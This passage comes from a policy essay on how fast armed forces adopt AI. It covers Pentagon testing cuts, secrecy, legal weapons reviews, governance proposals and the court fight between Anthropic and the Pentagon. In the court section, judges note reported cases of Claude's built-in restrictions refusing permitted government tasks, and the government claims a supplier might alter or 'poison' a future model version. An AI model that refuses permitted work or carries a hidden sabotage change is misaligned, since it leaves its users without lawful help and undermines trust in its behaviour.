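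The US military also has trouble using its own data. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said the Navy captured only a tiny fraction of the data from its warships' sensors. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do in a war lasting months. Lindsay expected AI to work well in logistics, but the Pentagon has advanced fastest in targeting, where mistakes are hardest to detect.

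Some comparisons are impossible because the facts are secret. GenAI.mil's user figures give little information about AI on classified networks, where much of the military's most important work takes place. Reporters can't get Maven's records through freedom of information requests, and no public source gives its error rate or the share of targets that people reject. Basic facts became harder to find in November 2026, when the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's redesigned website lists only the two most senior officials. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who now runs the Maven programme.

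## Whether rivalry, shifted costs and secrecy speed up military adoption

American forces adopted AI quickly for choosing targets but slowly for cheap drones, although in both cases they faced the same rivals, spent taxpayers' money and worked under much the same secrecy. So the three conditions Sullivan blames for fast military adoption can't be the whole explanation. Civilian industries may share some of them, and a condition that weakens the checks on a new system doesn't necessarily speed up its adoption.

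### Competition without an arms race

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, agrees that states compete over military AI. But in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition to argue that they were not in an arms race. That definition requires two or more comparable rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10%. In 2020 the United States spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its defence budget, so doubling that within a year would have raised total defence spending by only 0.7%. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at about 1%.

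The result of the spending test is now less clear. Steckler reports that US defence appropriations were about $1 trillion in 2026 and that President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, a rise of 50%. Congress may not approve the request, and an arms race would also need a rival whose spending jumped for the same reason. AI is also not the main cause of the proposed increase. The Pentagon requested $112.5 billion for AI-enabled command systems and for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which would be less than a quarter of the extra $500 billion even if it were all new money.

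Rivalry can still push armed forces towards AI without an arms race. Scharre prefers to call the situation a "security dilemma", in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make its rival less safe, the rival responds, and both may end up worse off. He worries most that if one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. But he expects this shift to take decades.

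He also told Rodriguez that working out how to use a new technology usually matters more in war than having it first. *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, gives the example of Prussia. By the late nineteenth century, all the major powers had railways and telegraph lines, but only Prussia built the organisation to exploit them in war. Its armies could gather faster than its opponents could react, and it won the wars that unified Germany. If AI is like the railways, an armed force that buys it early may gain little from its head start.

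### What armed forces learn in peace and in war

Companies have rivals too, but they usually find out sooner than armies do whether a new tool works. CEPA, a research organisation focused on European and American policy, considers revenue and market share the most reliable measures of an AI company's success. It adds that anyone can pick statistics to support almost any story about which country is winning an AI "race". An army at peace has no sales figures and no battles to learn from. Scharre thinks this lack of feedback often makes armed forces slow to adapt, and he notes that they lag behind companies in information technology and personnel practices. Software makes the problem worse because a general can't easily tell whose drones have the better algorithm, even if he can count the enemy's tanks.

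Sullivan argues that the same uncertainty will instead make commanders prepare for the worst and hurry. Both reactions can occur in one programme. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". Yet the aircraft took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment. Fear of falling behind can make an armed force skip a test without speeding up the whole programme.

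War supplies the missing feedback. Clark and colleagues describe a loop in which each engagement produces data, engineers use it to change software or tactics, and units receive the changes before the enemy can adjust. Ukraine's naval drone teams worked this way, repeatedly changing their boats' hulls, explosives and navigation, and a small force drove Russia's Black Sea Fleet from open water. The American loop is much slower because classification reviews add weeks, moving money adds months, and milestone approvals add years.

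Rivalry therefore speeds up adoption most when fighting shows each side what it is getting wrong, as it does for Ukraine and Russia but not for the United States and China. A short war against a weaker enemy may not be enough either. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) notes that Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during a 39-day war in which American forces dominated the skies. It warns that competitors who adapt more doggedly will overtake the US military unless it changes, which suggests that having a rival is not enough to make an armed force adapt.

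### Orders to use AI in companies

Several companies have given their staff orders like the Pentagon's to speed up AI adoption, although Sullivan writes that the Pentagon's order "has no analog in the private sector". The closest match is at Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Fortune (2025) reported that in spring 2025 Shopify's chief executive told teams to show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more people or resources. Hegseth's memo likewise put funding at risk for exercises that made no meaningful use of AI.

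Other companies have threatened people's careers rather than their budgets. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave employees a week to start using AI coding tools and fired those who didn't, according to another Fortune (2025) report. The accounting firm KPMG grades staff on AI use in their 2026 reviews. Google and Meta also consider AI use in engineers' reviews, Recruiting News Network reports. The consultancy Accenture, which has more than 770,000 employees, requires people to use its AI tools to win promotion. Its chief executive told a podcast that this rule followed three years of getting staff used to the technology, far longer than Hegseth's 30 days for each new model. Rogelberg (2026), in *If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things*, calls Accenture an exception among companies.

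Top-down orders to adopt AI are not unique to the military, since chief executives give them too. Other firms remain free to wait when one chief executive gives such an order, but so do other countries' armed forces when the Pentagon gives one. A fair comparison is between the Pentagon and one very large company, or between the world's armed forces and a whole industry.

Companies do face more outside resistance than the Pentagon, which has no customers to lose. When the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would put AI first, many users threatened to leave, and its chief executive softened his message within three weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Accenture doesn't apply its promotion rule to staff in 12 European countries or to those working on US federal contracts, Fortune (2026) reports.

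Orders to adopt a technology also achieve less than the people who issue them hope. Deloitte's survey of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders found that workers' access to AI had grown by 50% in a year, but fewer than 60% of those with access used it in their daily work. The Army's order to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones similarly achieved less than intended.

### Who can refuse a bad system

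Steamboat and factory owners also made other people bear the consequences of their failures until regulators stopped them. The Pentagon has a similar history with its own soldiers. Congress created an independent office to test weapons in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which asks Hegseth to reverse his cuts to the office. When bad equipment harms soldiers or wastes taxes, military AI is an ordinary case of shifted costs, and the testing office serves as the regulator, though the cuts have left it much weaker.

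Foreign civilians can't vote out the government that chose the weapon, and they have little chance of suing it. Two states at war also have no authority above them that could impose a pause. Scharre contrasts this with financial markets, where fast trading programs have caused sudden crashes and regulators require "circuit breakers" that halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly.

The people who choose military equipment may not suffer when it fails, even if soldiers do. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members. Scharre thinks armed forces' tolerance of accidents makes them more willing to continue with unreliable technology. Four crashes killed 30 service members during development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33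 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

Steckler believes that no commander would field equipment that put their own forces at unacceptable risk. That is hard to accept as a general rule, given the Osprey and his own examples of Marines who had to rely on the faulty M16 and soldiers who received untested body armour in the early 2000s. Equipment is easier to refuse when it is optional. A Marine in Vietnam needed a rifle, but the warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis could keep using his existing software.

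This suggests that shifted costs speed up some kinds of military AI more than others. A unit has good reason to reject a drone that might crash into its own helicopters. But if targeting software wrongly marks a house in an enemy city, the unit using it is safe and may never learn of the mistake. Commanders still have moral and legal reasons to care, but not the same fear for their own troops. American forces have adopted targeting software faster than autonomous drones, but drones also need factories, batteries and launchers, so the difference doesn't show that shifted costs were the cause.

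### How secrecy slows installation

Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding failures, but it also delays engineers' access to the work. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a new Pentagon engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Accrediting the Pentagon's own computing facilities takes 6 to 18 months, and classified or complex ones can take more than two years. Permission to run a system on a government network can take another 12 to 18 months. If an AI company releases a new version every four months, the one under review will be three or four versions out of date by the time officials approve it. In a mid-2026 survey, none of the Pentagon decision-makers who responded reported getting this permission in under six months.

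Secrecy causes only part of this delay. The reviews also look for weaknesses that hackers could exploit, which banks and hospitals have to check for too. The Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers didn't secure the rights. Still, secrecy does slow the military down, since a company that sells software to a bank doesn't have to wait a year before its engineers can see the bank's problem.

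Secrecy slows learning as well. Clark and colleagues describe a separation between the authorities governing military operations and those governing intelligence, which delays combat data from reaching the engineers who need it. Waiving rules doesn't increase the number of engineers with security clearances. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its flagship AI projects.

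Secrecy could speed up adoption in some ways. Sullivan notes that armed forces can make classified purchases quickly, and a secret project attracts no public protest. Delays also shrink once a supplier is approved for classified work. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, so their next models may arrive sooner. But secrecy usually seems to delay a system's installation and leave fewer people able to notice its faults afterwards.

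### Whether cutting tests speeds adoption

Hegseth's January memo lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, but Steckler warns that cutting it could leave soldiers with equipment they won't use. Kane and Chaudhry make the same argument about language models. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, soldiers learn to work around it, so the 30-day rule could put more AI on military computers while reducing how much of it people use. (Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.)

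The Pentagon has already cut its testing office sharply. In a memo dated 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. He said redundant work there was hindering rapid deployment, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Estimates of the cut range from half to three quarters because they start from different totals. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times (2025) put its total staff before the order at 94.

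*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's testing office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year, but each civilian post still had almost four programmes to cover, up from about two. Staff told GAO that they had to cover kinds of weapon they knew little about, and they lost access to test data for about two months. They also had less of the secure workspace needed to examine classified programmes, so secrecy hampered the Pentagon's own inspectors too.

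Some of the lost programmes had finished their tests and the Pentagon had cancelled others, so not every loss reduced oversight. But Military Times (2026) reports that the office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes and lacks expertise in electronic warfare. That gap is worrying because Switchblade drones performed badly against Russian jamming after limited early testing. GAO found a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. Outsiders would struggle to find one, because the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

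The history of missile defence suggests that less testing may not get weapons into use sooner. The Pentagon ordered its THAAD system in 1992 and began testing it in 1995. After years of failed tests, the manufacturer told Congress that it had rushed development, and the first system did not enter service until 2008. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found a similar problem in the fast-track route, where some programmes began with immature technology and then ran late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. Early testing takes time but may prevent a much longer redesign.

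The claim that soldiers use only what they trust is weaker, because they can trust an unreliable system. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked largely automatically, and their crews had become used to accepting whatever the system reported. Maven also spread despite a poor test result. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, against 84% for human analysts, yet its number of users doubled in 2026. No accuracy figure for its use in Iran is public. Users may value Maven for its speed, or for bringing many sources together on one screen, and its accuracy may have improved since the tests.

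Cutting tests will probably slow adoption most where a failure is obvious and endangers the user, as with a drone that has to fly near its own side's aircraft. Where users rarely find out about mistakes, they may keep using a bad system for years.

### What would settle the rest

Two parts of Sullivan's mechanism help explain fast military adoption. Rivalry speeds up adoption when combat gives quick feedback, and the ability to shift harm onto foreign civilians probably helps targeting software spread. Secrecy explains weak checks better than it explains fast adoption.

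| Condition | Does it exist outside armed forces? | Likely effect on military adoption | Data that would test this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry in peacetime | Yes, between companies | Earlier buying, but not clearly earlier use | Dates of purchase and of regular use for the same tool |
| Rivalry in war | Only in a milder form | Faster use of cheap tools that work | Time from a problem at the front to a fix in most units |
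| Harm to soldiers and taxpayers | Yes, where regulation is weak | Faster buying, with some refusal by users | How often units reject or abandon a system |
| Harm to foreign civilians | Seldom on this scale | Probably faster use in targeting | Error rates, time spent on each target, and civilian deaths |
| Secrecy | Partly, as trade secrets | Slower installation and weaker correction | Approval times on open and classified networks |

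Commercial chatbots offer the best chance of a fair test, because the Pentagon and private companies buy models from the same suppliers. Researchers could count the days from a model's public release until half the staff of a military headquarters use it every week, and do the same for an insurance company of similar size. If the headquarters were consistently faster than the insurer on unclassified work but slower on classified work, that would suggest that rivalry speeds up adoption and secrecy slows it. The Pentagon may already have some of the military data, since Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how quickly his flagship projects deploy their systems.

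The argument about trust needs to be tested. The Pentagon could give the same model to two sets of similar units, but give only one set the results of independent tests, including which tasks the model often fails. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, the informed units should be using the model more after six months. They might instead use it less but for more suitable tasks, and counting only the number of users would make that better outcome look like a failure.

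## What each view implies for governance

If AI spreads slowly, governments have time to see how people use it and to correct mistakes. If armed forces adopt it quickly and in secret, someone has to check it before it contributes to a strike. If the most capable models could shift the balance of power within a few years, governments may need to control the models themselves.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

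In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm without having to predict it. For example, a bank can confirm every large transfer through a second channel without knowing which model a fraudster might use to imitate a customer's voice. Narayanan and Kapoor build on work by Marchant and Stevens, who compare resilience with three other ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution both require a government to judge the danger before people use the technology, which is hard when it has so many uses. Liability applies after the harm, but causes are often difficult to prove, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

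Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. These include early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and support for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They also want governments to encourage competition and open models, and to spread regulation across several agencies instead of one. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

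Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain a capability. Governments can do this through export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would be very hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost of building one is small for a state and keeps falling. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive each year.

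"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one approved model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread because so many machines ran Windows. A government that relies on restricting access to a model has little protection left if someone steals it. The paper favors defending the targets of attacks instead. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for instance, work against a terrorist whether or not he has used a chatbot.

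The argument about enforcement is stronger against permanent restrictions than against temporary ones. A two-year delay could help if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their software, but it would do little if everyone relied on the restriction and repaired nothing, which is the complacency Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

"AI as Normal Technology" also objects to basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of millions of earlier crashes, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The paper also argues that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a fair objection to false precision, but a government that chooses not to act is also relying on a judgement about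 the risk.

### Rules for each use, and help with adoption

The normal view favours regulating AI by task rather than by model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because one insurer may use AI to read scanned forms and another to refuse claims. They also criticise laws that class every decision as either automated or not. Under such a law, a company that has people check a well-chosen sample of decisions faces the same burden as one that checks nothing, so companies have less reason to invent better forms of supervision.

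Regulation can speed up adoption too. A US law of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which gave people the confidence to do business online. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as training and open public data. But they are wary of haste, as when New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

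They also want policies to produce evidence. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't hear about, and researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI. Both problems are worse in armed forces, where the relevant records are often secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what armed forces should do, though parts of their framework transfer easily. A headquarters can build resilience by keeping enough staff who can plan without the software in case it fails. But a family whose house the software has wrongly marked as a target can't prepare for an error they don't know about, so resilience helps them much less and preventing the error matters more.

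### Legal duties at the design stage

Lawyers now concentrate on whether a particular strike is lawful. Sullivan argues that, at least in high-stakes operations, the law of armed conflict should also govern how developers design a system, so that its use will be "lawful by default". He also wants stronger reviews before use and oversight that can work under secrecy.

He doesn't describe such a design, but the reporting from Gaza suggests what one might include. A targeting program could require a second source before it passes on a name. It could record how long an analyst spent on each target, tell commanders which findings came from software, and keep a running total of expected civilian deaths across strikes. A commander could still override these features, but doing so would leave a record for investigators.

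Oversight bodies that work with secrets already exist. Committees of the US Congress hear classified evidence, and inspectors general can examine classified programmes. Their weakness is that they depend on the government to tell them the truth and on their own members to ask questions. Creating such bodies, as Sullivan urges, is therefore only a start. It is harder to give them staff who understand the software and a right to see its test results.

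He cites the nonproliferation agreements that followed nuclear weapons as evidence that law can adapt. That precedent is less encouraging for AI because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but an AI program can be copied to another computer within minutes.

### How a weapons review works

A weapons review is a legal check that a state makes before using a new weapon or method of war. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires one whenever a member state develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Pentagon policy has required reviews since the 1970s.

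Reviewers start with what the weapon does and how the armed force intends to use it. They check whether a treaty bans it outright, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then apply general rules. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and soldiers must be able to direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as use only at sea. The Protocol doesn't require a state to publish the result or let outsiders check it.

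Review works well for an artillery shell because the next thousand shells will behave like the one engineers tested. Software is harder to review because its behaviour depends on its surroundings and developers replace it. The figures below are invented.

| Invented test of an image-recognition system | Approved version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles it identifies correctly | 900 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |
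| Ambulances it identifies correctly | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 95% |

After the update, the system misidentifies ten times as many ambulances. That should alarm a lawyer, even though an engineer could truthfully call the update an improvement. The armed force may miss the problem if it reviews only the first version or looks only at overall accuracy.

One solution is to agree in advance which changes require a new legal review. Engineers would run the same tests on every version, including the cases that matter most legally, and send it back to the lawyers if any of those results fell below a set limit. This is practical for today's language models. A US court found in 2026 that Claude models on military systems do not change by themselves, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. But those tests cover security and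 performance and don't answer the legal question. A system's behaviour can also change when someone connects the same model to new data or gives it new instructions.

A state may also decide that decision-support software that recommends targets is not a weapon, and so does not need review under Article 36. Lawyers have a good argument that it does, because the article also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare. If that argument fails, systems such as Maven and Lavender could go unreviewed, although they have affected far more strikes than autonomous weapons have.

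### Buying faster without testing less

Those who expect armed forces to adopt AI slowly worry that useful tools will arrive too late or that soldiers won't trust them. Steckler therefore wants faster purchasing, along with training, secure supplies and proper tests.

A sensible way to choose which delays to cut is to ask whether people learn anything about the software from them. A unit that spends a month trying to make the software fail learns when to rely on it, but nobody learns anything about the software while an engineer waits for a security clearance. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats both kinds of delay as barriers. A reform based on Steckler's argument would let one base reuse another's security approval and would write rights to operational data into contracts, but it would not cut testing.

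This agenda resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals to support civilian adoption, since both would fund the people and equipment that a new tool needs. Sullivan would probably accept the tests but worry about the rest, because faster purchasing gives armed forces more AI before anyone has built the oversight he wants.

### Controls on the most capable models

If Alexander is right that AI could soon speed up its own development, waiting for evidence of harm is dangerous, because one laboratory could gain a decisive lead before most people had used its models. This view supports licences for the most capable models, outside testing, strong protection against theft, and limits on exports of advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly necessary, if superintelligence is coming. It could keep the number of developers small enough for a government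 to watch them all.

The main drawback is that the same few developers, and the government that oversees them, become very powerful. The government also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the best models for its own military.

The United States moved in this direction in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

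These events show that a government can take a model off the market quickly, so short-term control is more feasible than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay might suggest. They don't show that a government can keep rivals from building something similar. From Alexander's point of view, the framework also has a gap, because it concerns models that a company is about to release, and he worries most about those that laboratories use internally to build better AI.

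### Military exemptions and international talks

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reasons given in its preamble are that member states remain responsible for their own national security and that international law is a better framework for military AI. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use, the Act covers police who adopt a program that an army also uses. Sullivan's position and the normal view are both compatible with separate rules for armed forces, but the Act leaves military AI to international law, which has few rules written with AI in mind.

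American policy on autonomous weapons comes mainly from a Pentagon directive. The 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and engineers must retest software after changes. This is close to what Sullivan wants at the design stage. But the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It also doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a human. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because it is a policy rather than a statute.

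International agreement has been weaker. At the third summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the previous summit in Seoul.

States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014. They have focused largely on a two-part approach that would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. The convention's expert group works by consensus, so one state can block a result. Its mandate ran to the convention's review conference in November 2026, but even a successful report would only provide elements for a future agreement. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN General Assembly can act by majority,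 and more than 150 states supported further work in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

Sullivan wrote in March that even modest international efforts to constrain military AI seemed "dead on arrival", and the record since then gives little reason to disagree. Rivalry helps explain why, since a state that fears its opponent won't accept limits that the opponent might secretly break. But the failure to agree doesn't prove that armed forces adopt AI quickly, because a state may refuse a treaty simply to keep its options open.

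### Anthropic's two conditions

Because there are no treaties and domestic policy is easy to change, a supplier's contract is one of the few outside limits on military AI. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how strong that limit is. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the dispute's history in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

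American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under those terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company.

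The conflict began that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was never written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about a person, and AI could combine millions of such records into detailed profiles. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against uses of AI that the law doesn't cover.

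The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the law, not a company, should determine how the military fights. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The Pentagon worried that an officer couldn't wait for a reply if missiles were minutes away. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

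On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

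Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Both men allowed a transition of up to six months, so American forces could still use Claude when the war with Iran began the next day.

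### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon issued its formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled for the company. The 2010 law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or secretly subvert it. She found that Congress meant the law to cover hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

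The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The evidence showed that the company can't access a model once it is on military systems and can't see what users ask it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could try this, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. In her view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers in its public criticism, and she found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech.

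Her order also shows how a safeguard designed for secret decisions can fail. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and Congress didn't ask for more. The Pentagon's rules required its intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead. The day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

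On 25 September, the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in a case about a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more AI regulation. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes his view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block tasks the contract allowed.

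The majority had a serious point, because a refusal can endanger a soldier who is counting on an answer even if it isn't sabotage, and no test can rule out every unexpected refusal. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every company's models have these problems, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. One refusal it cited there occurred in the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix it. The case for singling out Anthropic therefore depends mostly on whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust the company.

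Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thinks the California ruling gave this too little weight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the uncertainty arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former heads of the armed services and from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, who acted in a personal capacity.

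On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November, and neither side had announced a settlement. The Pentagon can for now remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling went against the wider bans on other agencies' use of Claude and on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

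### Whether a supplier can act as a brake

Even if Anthropic won its lawsuits outright, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's conditions. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits concern how severely the government may punish a company for refusing its terms, so they can't settle whether the military may use AI for the purposes Anthropic prohibited.

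Competition weakens the conditions a single supplier sets. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and by May several of them had approval for highly classified work. Conditions would work better if every leading developer insisted on them. But each has a reason to give way, because it could then win the business that the others refuse.

Anthropic also couldn't enforce its terms while they applied, because it had no technical means to block a prohibited use on military systems and couldn't observe one. It relied on the Pentagon to honour them. The terms also didn't cover the most consequential known use of Claude, helping people choose targets in Iran, because a human commander made the final decision.

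The terms did have some effect. They made a private disagreement about surveillance and autonomous weapons public. The military also couldn't replace Claude immediately, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. A supplier has more influence once its product is part of daily work, but a buyer that has learned this will avoid depending on one company again.

Refusal can also be expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the bans took effect again, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in total in 2026. The D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation in April, describing the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and giving more weight to the military's need for AI in wartime. This supports Sullivan's argument that legal checks weaken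 when a government invokes national security, although the California ruling shows that they don't disappear.

The Pentagon is right that a private company lacks the democratic authority to set limits for the armed forces, but Anthropic is also right that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. Congress could resolve much of the conflict by writing its own limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would apply to every supplier. No company would then need a veto.

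### What holds up under all four views

Some policies, most clearly better measurement, are worth having whichever view proves correct. Armed forces could report to cleared overseers how often targeting software is wrong, how long people spend on each target, and how many recommendations they reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could use these figures to see whether people supervise high-stakes AI, and Sullivan could use them to see where the checks have failed. The figures would also help the soldiers Steckler writes about decide what to trust. If AI is abnormal everywhere, they would give early warning that machines were taking over decisions.

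Independent testing also helps under every view, provided that testers examine each new version and lawyers see the results. So do whistleblower protections, repairs to vulnerable software, and training that lets staff work without AI when it fails. These policies have drawbacks. For example, testing can delay a tool that soldiers need, so an armed force at war may accept a shorter test. It should then limit how soldiers use the tool until the full testing is complete.

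Other policies help under one view and do harm under another.

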